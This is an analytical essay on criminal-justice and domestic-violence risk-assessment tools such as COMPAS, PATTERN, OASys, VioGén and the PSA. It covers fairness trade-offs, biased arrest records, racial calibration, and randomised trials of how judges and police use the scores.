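Courts could equalise false positive rates by using a different cut-off for each group. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) measured a policy's net benefit as the benefit of the violent crimes it prevents, minus a fixed amount for each person detained. They proved that the best policy is one cut-off for everyone if there is no fairness rule, and a separate cut-off for each race if false positive rates must be equal. For example, a court might detain white defendants who score above 4 and Black defendants who score above 6.

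In the invented groups A and B above, a court could raise the cut-off for group A so that it detains only people with a 50% risk. The false positive rate in group A would fall from 51% to 14%, close to group B's 15%. The court would release 400 more people from group A, each with a 30% risk. Of these, 280 would have been detained unnecessarily, and the other 120 would commit a violent crime. The court would still detain the 150 people in group B who also have a 30% risk.

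Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the effect of equalising false positive rates for violent crime in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violence. If 25% is the right cut-off for detention, equalising the rates with the least harm requires cut-offs of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. Their text gives the 17% cut-off to Black defendants, but this must be a mistake, because their explanation and the arithmetic both require 31%. The court would then jail white defendants with a risk between 17% and 25%, which it considers acceptable, and release Black defendants with a risk between 25% and 31%, which it considers too dangerous.

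Most victims of violence know their attacker, and most violent crime takes place between people of the same race, so Corbett-Davies and Goel expect Black communities to bear most of the harm from those releases. Domestic violence is the clearest case, because the likely victim is the defendant's partner. If a white man and a Black man each had a 28% risk of attacking their partners again, the court would jail the white man and release the Black man. A rule meant to prevent discrimination would therefore give the Black man's partner less protection.

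There is still a serious argument for separate cut-offs. The calculation assumes that a day in jail does the same harm whoever serves it. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that detaining Black defendants may do more social harm, as the legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued, and in that case a higher cut-off for them could be right. But a cut-off chosen for this reason would equalize false positive rates only by coincidence. Separate cut-offs would also have to survive the heightened scrutiny that American courts apply to any government decision that explicitly depends on race.

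A less divisive remedy is to change what a high score leads to. Chouldechova showed that if every defendant labelled higher-risk receives the same extra penalty, the average difference in penalty between two groups' non-reoffenders equals the penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the penalty were an extra year in jail, ProPublica's gap of 21 percentage points would mean that Black defendants who do not reoffend serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who do not reoffend. A one-month penalty would cut the difference to about six days. Courts cannot remove the gap in error rates by choosing a better formula, but they can limit the harm each error does, for example by offering supervision or social services in place of detention.

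When a high rating brings help, as it does for a victim of domestic violence, the disadvantage moves to the other group. Suppose groups A and B are women who have reported a partner, and the police protect everyone with a risk of 25% or more. They would miss 15% of the women in group A who are later attacked and 53% of those in group B, where more of the attacks come from men who were rated less dangerous. Also protecting the 800 women in group B with a 10% risk would cover the rest of that group's victims, but the police would then be refusing the same protection to 400 women in group A at the same risk.

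## How unequal records and weak validation affect minority groups

Chouldechova's equation depends on rearrest figures, and police record some people's offences more completely than others'. This can distort both the outcome a tool learns to predict and the information it uses to predict it. A tool may also rank some groups less accurately than others, which nobody will notice unless they test it on each group.

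### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Designers usually train their tools on arrests because there is no full record of crimes. Suppose the north and south of a city each have 1,000 people on probation. In each half, 400 have committed an offence before, and 320 of those will commit another within two years. The other 600 never offend. Police patrol the north more heavily, so they catch half of the offenders there and only a quarter in the south. A simple tool rates anyone with an earlier arrest as high risk.

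| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People who offend again | 320 | 320 |
| Rated high risk | 200 | 100 |
| High-risk people who offend again | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| High-risk people arrested again | 80 (40%) | 20 (20%) |
| Low-risk people who offend again | 160 of 800 (20%) | 240 of 900 (27%) |
| Low-risk people arrested again | 80 of 800 (10%) | 60 of 900 (7%) |

People in the two halves offend at the same rate, but the tool rates twice as many people in the north as high risk. An auditor who compares the ratings with later arrests will conclude that the tool is too lenient towards the north, because police rearrested 40% of the high-risk people there and 20% of those in the south. Broward County had a weaker version of this pattern. Defenders of COMPAS took it to mean that the scores, if anything, understated Black defendants' risk, but it could also mean that police catch a larger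 share of Black offenders.

Suppose the designer now adds the district as an input and gives each of the four groups its own arrest rate as a score, which is 40%, 20%, 10% or 7%. These scores are perfectly calibrated against arrests in both districts, so the tool passes the audit. But a northerner with a record has twice the score of a southerner who is equally likely to offend. Among people without a record, the southerner is more likely to offend, because a clean record is weaker evidence of not offending where police make fewer arrests, yet the northerner has the higher score.

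Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, quote a 2024 paper by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, which argues that living in a heavily policed area makes a person more likely to be arrested. If two people have the same record, the one from that area has therefore probably committed fewer crimes. A tool trained on arrests may predict crime better if it ignores neighbourhood, even though it then predicts arrests worse.

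### Drug offences and serious violence

How closely real records resemble the invented ones depends on how police learn of a crime. People who buy drugs don't report the sale, so drug arrests depend on where officers patrol and whom they search. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite American figures in which Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but only about 12.5% of illegal drug users. Black and white people use marijuana at the same rate, but police arrest Black people for possessing it about twice as often. In New York's stop-and-frisk programme, officers found what they were looking for in 11% of stops of white people but only 2.5% of stops of Black people, which suggests that they stopped Black people on weaker evidence.

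Serious violence usually has a victim or witness who calls the police, so police records of it depend less on patrols. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think that arrests for violence are badly biased too, but their evidence is weaker. They say that Black people make up a larger share of those arrested for violence than of those convicted of it, but they compare arrests from 2015 with state court convictions from 2006. They also cite research that finds no racial difference in violent offending after controlling for poverty, neighbourhood crime and policing. That research suggests that social conditions explain the difference, which doesn't show that the arrests were wrong.

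Homicide figures help show whether the gap in recorded serious violence is real, because police count nearly all killings wherever they patrol. Home Office figures quoted by Statewatch show that in the year to March 2018, Black people were victims of homicide at 4.7 times the white rate. At least part of the gap is therefore probably real. Statewatch also notes that people of every ethnicity from poor areas are over-represented in the homicide data.

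A tool that predicts "any new arrest" mixes the two kinds of record. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that designers should not use drug arrests to predict reoffending at all. But arrests for violence are much rarer, so a tool trained only on them has less data to learn from.

### Why leaving out race changes little

American federal prisons use PATTERN to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. The tool combines 15 factors, including age, criminal record, misconduct in prison and completed courses, but not race. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) applies it to 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019.

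| | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest band of criminal history | 33% | 12% |
| No history of violence | 53% | 32% |
| Aged under 26 | 3% | 8% |
| Finished high school or equivalent | 84% | 68% |
| Rated medium or high risk of any reoffending | 38% | 59% |

The tool reproduces most of the racial difference without using race, because the other facts it uses differ between the groups. Criminal history usually matters most. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a study of the tool used in American federal probation, in which criminal history accounted for 66% of the gap between Black and white people's average scores. That study concluded that criminal history is not a proxy for race and that the tool was probably unbiased. They reply that criminal records partly reflect policing. How much a record shows about a person's behaviour depends on what is in it. A robbery conviction is much better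 evidence than an arrest for possessing marijuana.

Dressel and Farid's regression on age and earlier convictions matched the accuracy of COMPAS, so a designer could probably drop variables that correlate with race, such as income, schooling and neighbourhood, with little loss of accuracy. Dropping the criminal record would reduce accuracy much more, but the record also accounts for most of the racial gap. A compromise is to narrow the record, for example by counting convictions instead of arrests and leaving out minor drug offences.

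Age and sex raise a different problem from police records, because they don't depend on where police patrol. Young people offend more, so a group with more young members will have higher average scores. Leaving out sex would make the scores less fair to women. PATTERN has separate scales and cut-offs for men and women because their risk factors differ, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

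### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued that requiring equal error rates would lead to the release of more dangerous people. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this danger is overstated because researchers measure it using arrests. If police arrest Black people too readily, a change that makes a tool worse at predicting arrests may leave it just as good, or even better, at predicting crime, as the invented city shows. They also point out that designers can usually find several models with about the same accuracy, some of which treat groups more equally than others.

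Their experiment with the Broward data supports the argument less well. They report that COMPAS scored Black defendants 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people, and conclude that race caused the difference. They matched or reweighted defendants to make the Black and non-Black groups similar, but these methods can balance only the variables in the data. They say they control for criminal history, but their listed variables include age, sex, language, marital status and custody status, with no criminal record. COMPAS relies heavily on criminal record, so differences in it could account for the gap.

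Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also claim that AI models amplify the bias in their data. In the Broward data, Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score. A regression trained on those data was 2.66 times as likely to give Black defendants a high score as others. But the first figure describes scores that COMPAS had already given, and the second describes a model trained to imitate them. A model that predicts only whether a score is high tends to exaggerate differences, because it gives each person whichever rating is more common among similar people. If 55% of one type of defendant had high scores, it may rate all of them high. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that the test doesn't measure COMPAS itself.

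Their main test applied two fairness rules in turn. One required the model to rate the same share of Black defendants as of other defendants low risk, and the other required equal error rates for the two groups. They checked the results on 1,244 people, 441 of whom police had rearrested. The table is calculated from their counts.

| | Equal shares rated low: before | After | Equal error rates: before | After |
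|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 300 | 23 | 431 | 219 |
| Rearrested people rated high | 210 | 20 | 290 | 180 |
| Other people rated high | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 66% | 77% | 76% |

The model that equalized the two groups' rates of low ratings did so by rating 1,221 of the 1,244 people low. It missed 421 of the 441 people whom police rearrested, and its accuracy was barely above the 65% that predicting no rearrest for everyone would achieve. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say the extra misses are acceptable because they correct for biased arrests. But the number of non-Black defendants rated high also fell, from 82 to 9, and they give no reason to think that police had arrested too many non-Black defendants. They concede that a fairness rule could correct too much or too little, but do not establish which happened here.

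The rule about error rates did better. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and the gap in false positive rates between Black and other defendants fell from 17 points to 5. This was partly because the model rated about half as many people as high risk. It wrongly flagged 102 fewer people but missed 110 more who were rearrested, the same trade-off any court makes when it raises a cut-off. Both starting models are also more accurate than other researchers' models using Broward data, which are right about two-thirds of the time, and the article doesn't explain why.

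Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that a tool's accuracy in predicting arrests is a poor measure of how much a fairness rule harms the public. To show that a particular rule does no harm, however, researchers would need to estimate how much arrests overstate one group's offending, separately for drug and violent offenses.

### PATTERN by race and sex

A federal prisoner's PATTERN risk rating affects how soon he can leave. Under the First Step Act of 2018, eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit towards early release or transfer for every 30 days in the scheme. Those who stay at minimum or low risk on both the general and violent scales earn another five days per 30, which adds about six months of credit over three years. According to GAO, prisoners rated medium or high must also petition the warden before they can use their credits.

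The table shows how the general scale performed for men, based on their last assessment before release. "Rearrested" includes any return to federal prison within three years.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 43% | 50% | 42% | 72% | 28% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% | 12% |
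| Medium or high ratings that were right | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% | 67% |
| Minimum or low ratings followed by rearrest | 26% | 28% | 27% | 53% | 14% |
| Rearrest rate compared with white men with the same score | – | −6.6 points | −4.3 | +12.5 | −9.3 |

PATTERN ranks Black men less accurately than white men, although an AUC of 0.75 is still high for an offender tool. More worrying, the last row shows that Black men were rearrested less often than white men with the same score, so the tool overstated their risk. COMPAS had unequal error rates, but its higher ratings were right about equally often for Black and white defendants. PATTERN's general scale fails on both measures for Black men. The impossibility theorem is no justification for this, because a tool can be calibrated for every group even when base rates differ. If police also arrest Black men too readily, the true overstatement is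 larger than 6.6 points.

By contrast, the ratings underestimated risk for Native American men. More than half of those rated minimum or low risk were rearrested, so officials could infer very little from a low rating.

The violence scale partly reverses the pattern. Black men were arrested for violence at a rate 4.9 percentage points higher than white men with the same violence score. But the National Institute of Justice counts weapons offences as violence, and police often find illegal guns by searching people, so part of the difference may come from whom police search.

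Black and white women had almost the same average general score, 20.5 and 20.3, but 27% of the Black women and 34% of the white women were rearrested. At the same score, Black women's rearrest rate was 7.9 percentage points lower, compared with 6.9 points lower among women released a year earlier. The overstatement of Black men's risk had also grown. The tool ranked Black women by risk slightly more accurately than white women, with an AUC of 0.783 compared with 0.775, so testing only the AUC would have missed that it overstated Black women's risk. Results for Native American and Asian women are based on only 248 and 96 people.

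Officials have known about these differences for years. An NPR report carried by Connecticut Public (2022) described mathematical errors that had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk category. The Justice Department corrected the errors in a new version, but said that it would "neither exacerbate nor solve" the racial bias. The department also moved the cut-offs, which reduced the racial difference in how many people were rated low. In January 2026, GAO still described that version as the most recent. The department's duty to report to Congress each year on the Act expired in 2025.

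Since September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons has worked with the University of California, Berkeley, on using reconvictions instead of rearrests. This would exclude arrests that did not lead to conviction, but it would help prisoners only if the designers also recalculated the weights. If arrests of Black people lead to conviction less often, their current scores will look even more inflated when compared with convictions.

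### OASys by ethnicity

The Ministry of Justice's own research found that the predictors in OASys, the system that prison and probation staff use in England and Wales, were more accurate for white offenders than for Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity offenders, and worked "less well for black offenders" in particular. Statewatch quotes this finding from Philip Howard's chapter on predicting reoffending by age, gender and ethnicity, in the 2015 collection of OASys studies by Moore, Pike and colleagues.

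A lower AUC for one group means that the tool confuses safer and more dangerous people in that group more often, so more of them get a rating that doesn't fit and are supervised too closely or too loosely. It does not by itself mean that the group's scores are too high. The size of the difference also matters. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four models on American data and found each more accurate for white people than for Black people, but only by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points.

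The OASys result may also be out of date. The same collection presented updated predictors, and the ministry retested all of its reoffending tools in *Revalidation* (2024). It found that the predictor for sexual reoffending had become less accurate. Courts and probation services that rely on these scores need current figures for each ethnic group, including calibration as well as AUC.

### Victims whose abuse the police don't record

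For a victim of domestic violence, the dangerous mistake is a score that is too low. Suppose 1,000 women born in a country and 1,000 recent migrants report their partners to the police for abuse, and partners attack 200 women in each group again. If 60% of the victims born in the country and 30% of the migrant victims report the new attack, police will record 120 and 60 attacks. A tool fitted to those records will put the risk at 12% for women born in the country and 6% for migrants. If police protect women who score above 10%, they will protect every woman born in the country and no migrants. The scores would still be perfectly calibrated against police records, because migrants whose attacks went unreported would count as correctly rated low risk.

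A woman may not report abuse because she fears the police or depends on her husband for her right to stay in the country. Tools that rely on police records predicted best in the British studies, but they are also the most affected by missing reports. They have no history for a couple who have just arrived, and the man's earlier violence abroad may not be in the files. Heavy policing of minority men can have the opposite effect, because a long arrest record raises the risk rating and brings the woman more protection.

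Questionnaires depend on what a woman can tell the officer. If she speaks through an interpreter, or a relative translates, she may leave out the worst abuse, and an officer using DASH may wrongly take the missing answers as a sign of lower risk. Under VioGén's rules, Spanish officers should check a woman's account with relatives and witnesses, which is harder if her family lives in another country. The Basque EPV-R adds a point for foreign origin, whatever the woman's own circumstances.

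A form built around one violent partner fits badly when a woman's father, brothers and in-laws all threaten her for leaving a marriage. DASH has honour-based violence in its name, but the criminologist Sarah Pemberton argues in Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers ‘snapshot’ of risks for domestic abuse* (2025) that it fails to reflect the lives of victims from the "global majority", meaning people who are not white. She says the form misses life histories and cultural context, and that practitioners use it inconsistently because they understand domestic abuse differently. This is expert opinion without error rates, but more than half of police forces still used DASH, according to a BBC freedom of information request.

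Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza compared ethnic groups when they tested their model built on police records. The model performed better for some groups than others, but it outperformed the officers' grades for every group. They tested it against crimes that the police had recorded, so the comparison can't show how many minority women suffered unreported attacks. To find that out, researchers would have to ask the women themselves, as the Oklahoma team did, and do so in the women's own languages.

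## What officers and judges do with a score

A score affects people only when an officer or judge acts on it. A tool's AUC would stay the same if every judge ignored the score. To find out how a tool affects victims or defendants, researchers have to compare decisions and outcomes in cases where officers or judges see the score with those in cases where they don't.

A score can change what happens to someone only if the officer or judge reads it, understands what it predicts and makes a different decision because of it. This is possible only where the score implies a different decision from the one they would have made anyway. The new decision must also be effective, which requires an available patrol, a place in a refuge or a release condition that works.

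Suppose a court hears 1,000 cases and the tool's recommendation differs from the judge's initial decision in 300 of them. The judge switches to the tool's recommendation in 60 of those, and the choice of bail affects whether the defendant offends in one case out of 20. Showing the judge the score then changes whether three defendants offend, even if the tool ranks everyone perfectly. These figures are invented, but they are close to the results of a trial in Wisconsin, described below.

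### How often Spanish police change the VioGén level

In 95% of cases, Spanish officers keep the risk level that VioGén calculates, according to a 2014 source that Eticas cites. Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure in 2024. Officers may raise the level but not lower it, so they must be raising it in about one case in 20.

The ministry says the officer remains in charge, and officials told the New York Times that police are trained to overrule the software when the evidence calls for it. Eticas thinks officers treat the risk level as more than a recommendation and have in effect handed the decision to the software.

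The 95% figure can't settle this dispute, since officers might keep a level because they trust the software too much or because they agree with it. Independent assessors often agree. In the Wisconsin trial, judges who had not seen the score still made the decision it recommended 70% of the time. Officers can also change a VioGén level without overriding it, because they decide how to mark each indicator and can redo the first assessment within 72 hours. An officer who thinks a level is too low can ask more questions and enter the answers. The ministry could test for over-reliance by comparing women whose level officers raised with women who had the same calculated level but whose level officers left unchanged. If the first group suffered many more attacks despite the extra protection, the officers who raised levels were noticing real danger, and others should probably raise levels more often.

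Workload is one likely reason officers leave the automatic level unchanged. Eticas cites a 2020 study in which officers relied more on that level when the Covid-19 pandemic gave them more work. Raising a case from medium to high also means colleagues must check on the man frequently and reassess the case within seven days instead of 30.

Fear of blame could lead officers either to keep the calculated risk level or to raise it. An officer who keeps it can point to the software if the woman is attacked, while an officer who raises it has to justify the patrols. But an officer who fears being blamed for a death has a reason to raise the level in every doubtful case. Officers rarely change the level, which suggests that the fear of being blamed for a death is weaker or that they rarely have doubts. Trust may also matter, since an officer with one tired and frightened witness may reasonably prefer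 a formula that its designers tested on thousands of cases.

The ministry's resources also affect a woman's risk level. Eticas describes how Juan José López-Ossorio set the cut-offs for an earlier version of the form. He wanted the lowest cut-off to miss few cases and most serious cases to score above medium, but he also wanted the number of women at each level to suit the resources available to protect them. Eticas' summary of its audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, goes further and claims that the system gives only as many extreme ratings as resources allow. That overstates the evidence, because the cut-offs are fixed, so a sudden rise in dangerous cases would produce more extreme ratings.

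Women may never learn their own risk level. Only 35% of the women Eticas interviewed had been told theirs, and more than 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Eticas worked with a foundation for survivors, so these women may not be typical, and it interviewed them before the 2025 overhaul. If Koppa is right that officers saved American women's lives by telling them how much danger they were in, then showing the level only to officials loses part of the benefit.

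### Kentucky's bail reform

American judges have no rule like Spain's, which ties protective measures to the risk level, and they depart from scores much more often than Spanish police do. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argue from evidence in Kentucky and Virginia that a tool's effects depend heavily on how judges use it.

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring risk assessment in bail decisions. The law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could depart from that default if they gave a reason, which could be brief.

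In a 2018 study, Megan Stevenson examined the reform's effects in more than a million criminal cases. Judges considerably changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. One explanation is that many defendants released without paying would previously have paid to get out. With more people released, missed hearings and new offences before trial both rose. The changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits.

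Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that more than half of the early gain had disappeared by 2016. It adds that later changes in the law gave judges more freedom to ignore the recommendations, so habit may not fully explain the decline.

In a 2019 paper, the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode the new default recommendation of release more often for Black defendants with a moderate score than for similar white defendants with the same score. Stevenson, quoted in Criminal Legal News, explains that judges read "moderate" as low risk when the defendant was white and as a warning when the defendant was Black. Judges also followed the new default less often in counties with larger Black populations.

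After allowing for different trends in different regions, Stevenson's study found that the reform had no effect on racial gaps in detention. This is compatible with Albright's result. Albright examined the first bail decision, and part of the racial gap in that study comes from differences between counties, which Stevenson's adjustment for regions would tend to remove. A test of the tool alone could not have revealed the problem, because even a fair score can lead to unequal treatment if judges follow it for one group and override it for another.

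In a later paper, Albright separated the effect of the prediction from that of the advice that came with it. Kentucky judges received the same predictions before and after the 2011 law, but after it a low or moderate risk level came with a recommendation of release. Judges then became more lenient toward defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk, compared with those just above it. Albright thinks an official recommendation protects a judge's reputation if a released defendant commits a violent crime. This is the best evidence that fear of blame affects how people use a score, and it suggests that the recommendation attached to a score can matter as much as the score itself.

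Kentucky also tried automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences, with no bail and no decision by a judge. Albright (2025) found that this programme cut the total hours that arrested people spent in detention by 43%. Missed hearings rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, which could be chance. For each additional missed hearing, people spent 26 fewer days in jail in total. A default has more effect when nobody can override it, though the comparison with the 2011 reform is loose because this programme covered only minor cases.

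### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. If the score was below a cut-off, the form recommended a punishment other than prison. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) found that judges responded by giving longer sentences than before to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. It found no reliable evidence that this change reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

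Part of the reason was the defendants' age. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score a lot, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy because they think a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same theft. They therefore gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores indicated. Once judges set aside one of the strongest predictors, using the rest of the score can't do much to reduce reoffending.

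A judge who departs from a score may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that something else mattered more. This weakens some claims that judges predict badly, because researchers often infer a judge's prediction from the sentence.

Judges in Virginia also departed from the score for reasons that are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status and employment predicted lighter sentences than the score suggested, while Black defendants received longer ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suspect bias against people outside the judge's own group.

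### Which overrides improve on the score

An override helps only if the judge has relevant information that the tool lacks. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) tested this in an American bail system that assigned cases to judges at random. They compared the defendants each judge released with those an algorithm would have released if it had released the same number. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer.

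To find out what the better judges were doing, the researchers collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, an address in another state, aggravating circumstances and the pretrial officer's recommendation. They then trained models to predict each group's decisions. Adding these facts made the better judges' decisions easier to predict and the other judges' decisions harder to predict. The better judges therefore seem to use this information consistently, while the others seem to respond to it erratically or react to something else.

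Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were much less likely than the others to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The other judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address hardly predicted whether someone would break the conditions of release. The study included only 62 judges, so the better group was very small, and the explanation for its success is tentative.

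The Intercept (2020) describes a Kentucky case with a similar reason for suspicion. Police arrested Demontez Campbell for burglary after what Campbell says was a domestic dispute at the house where he lived. He was from Louisville, about an hour's drive away, and the authorities took this as a sign that he might flee.

Whether judges should override less also depends on the tool. In Angelova and colleagues' study, most judges did worse than the algorithm. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges who had not seen the PSA made fewer errors than they would have made by following its recommendations.

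### The Dane County trial

The Dane County trial is the strongest test of giving judges a score because it randomised the cases in which they saw it. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioners who decide on bail at a defendant's first hearing saw the PSA in a random half of cases, as did the prosecution and defence. The researchers then followed the defendants for two years.

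According to an earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff calculated the scores for every case, and the case number determined whether the judge saw them. A clerk gave out the numbers in order and nobody else knew which would come next, so prosecutors could not control whether the judge saw the scores for a particular case.

Seeing the score shifted decisions modestly in the recommended direction. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new offences, commissioners released 45% without cash bail when they saw the PSA and 58% when they did not. Most of the difference was an increase in bail of $500 or less.

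The trial found none of the benefits the county had hoped for, and no harm. Police rearrested 28% of defendants in cases with the PSA and 27% in cases without it, a difference probably due to chance. Griffin and colleagues also found no effect on violent offences, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests to test whether the score made decisions more accurate. Randomisation gets around the selective labels problem because the share of defendants who would offend if released must be about the same in both groups.

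In an invented example, each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, judges set cash bail for 250 people, and 150 of those they release offend. With the score, judges set cash bail for 260, and 140 of those they release offend. Ten fewer released defendants offend, so judges with the score must have set bail for ten more people who would have offended. They also set bail for ten more people in total, so the number of needless bails is unchanged. The researchers don't need to know how many people in each group would have offended, because that number cancels out when they subtract one group's results from the other's.

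This method showed no significant improvement when applied to the real cases. Judges who saw the PSA agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but their overall error rate did not change. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it did worse. They ran that test no later than 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The first is that the PSA ranked risk badly in Dane County, where rates of missed hearings rose only a little as the score for missing a hearing increased. The second is that cash bail barely changes behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave if released without bail but behave if they had to pay.

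The second explanation is enough to account for the result. Judges who had not seen the PSA made decisions that differed from it in 30% of cases, and showing it to judges increased agreement by about six cases per 100. If the bail decision changes the outcome for only one defendant in 20, those six changes would alter about three outcomes per 1,000 cases. Some changes were towards cash bail and others towards release, so their effects would partly cancel out. With about 950 cases in each group, the interim data could not reliably detect a difference in rearrests smaller than about four percentage points. The trial therefore can't prove that the score had no effect on crime, but it gives good reason to think that any effect was tiny.

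Less rigorous studies have had more favourable results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 analysis in which Viljoen and colleagues examined 22 studies of courts and other agencies that adopted risk tools. The odds of imprisonment fell by 37% on average and the odds of reoffending by 15%. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, because agencies often adopt a tool along with other reforms.

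### Why the same score can raise or lower detention

Each area writes its own table of PSA recommendations, so a score of 4 for missing a hearing could lead to release with text reminders in one county and cash bail in the next. Neither response follows from the score alone, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing if released, not how officials should respond.

The recommendation's effect depends on what judges would have done without it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomised trial of the PSA, covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there make the first decision from a file, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. They usually have only a short sworn statement from the arresting officer, the charges and whatever criminal record they look up. The table compares this trial with the one in Dane County. Its percentages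 are calculated from the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint and from the Utah figures.

| | Dane County, PSA hidden | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judges set cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |
| Judges set cash bail when the PSA recommended release | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
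| Judges set cash bail when it did not | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |

The recommendations were about equally lenient in Dane County and Utah, but Utah's judges were stricter. Dane County judges rarely set cash bail, so the PSA led them to be stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others, and their overall use of cash bail hardly changed. Utah judges set cash bail in four cases out of five, so the PSA could do almost nothing except lead them to release more people. If Dane County had written a table that recommended cash bail for every score above 2, the same predictions would probably have increased its use there.

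Even in Utah, judges who saw a recommendation to release followed it only 28% of the time, while judges who had not seen it released the defendant in 20% of such cases. About 17% of defendants whose judges saw recommendations were later arrested or cited for a new offence, compared with about 16% of those whose judges did not, a difference small enough to be chance.

Whether the Utah change was an improvement depends partly on values. Imai and colleagues assign weights to the harm of setting cash bail, of a new offence and of the regret of having held someone needlessly, then vary those weights. The more harm a person thinks cash bail does, the more clearly the decisions made with the PSA are better.

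Imai and colleagues also argue that a risk score predicts what happens without cash bail, but a judge needs to know whether bail would change anything. Bail makes no difference to whether someone offends if they would behave the same way with or without it. Some people offend only if they are released without bail, and others offend only because of the bail, for instance after losing a job in jail. Two defendants with the same 40% risk can belong to different groups. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that would take this into account, but they have not built one for courts to use. The same problem arises in domestic violence cases. A woman at high risk may need a new lock, a refuge or the man's arrest, and her VioGén level alone doesn't show which would work.

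### Over-reliance and disregard

Over-reliance means accepting a score despite having evidence that should have led one to question it. Disregard means ignoring a score that would have improved the decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence of over-reliance among judges, and the fading effects in Kentucky and Virginia suggest disregard instead. The law review article *Judging Risk* reports a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. Laboratory experiments also show people holding to their own view. In one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their prediction after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases. In another, the advice made people more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying it.

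Over-reliance is a more plausible danger among Spanish police than among judges. Judges are independent, and in most courts they hear from both sides. A police officer works under orders, has a queue of cases, and uses a system that attaches duties to each risk level and lets the officer change the level in only one direction. Lobna Hemid's case fits this pattern, since the police accepted the low rating and had not interviewed the neighbours who heard her screams.

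If officers or judges must give written reasons only when they depart from the score, accepting it becomes the easier choice. That may help in a court where judges ignore good advice, but in Spain it would discourage officers from raising a risk level that is already hard to change. Eticas instead recommends that officers add a written professional opinion to every VioGén score, which would make them also think about the cases where they keep the score. This would take more time, and officers with a heavy workload might paste in the same sentence for each woman.

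Kentucky's experience suggests that a weak requirement to give reasons achieves little, since judges gradually returned to their old habits while it was in force. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned judges or officers to a stricter requirement, so the effect of a stricter version is unknown.

The evidence on training is also indirect. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that courts could teach judges to take aggravating circumstances seriously and to stop treating an out-of-state address as a sign of danger. Courts could also show judges how their own overrides turned out, which most never learn. But training would not have changed much in Virginia, where judges were lenient toward young defendants on principle. In Dane County, training judges to follow the PSA more closely would probably have made their decisions worse, so a court should check that a score outperforms its own judges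 before teaching them to trust it.

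## Errors, secrecy and the right to challenge a score

Someone has to check that software calculates a risk score as its designers intended before a court asks whether the score does better than its judges. In the Netherlands, nobody did this for about seven years with OxRec, a reoffending risk calculator that Oxford researchers built from Swedish prison records. The Dutch justice inspectorate reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) that probation staff had never had a correct result from it.

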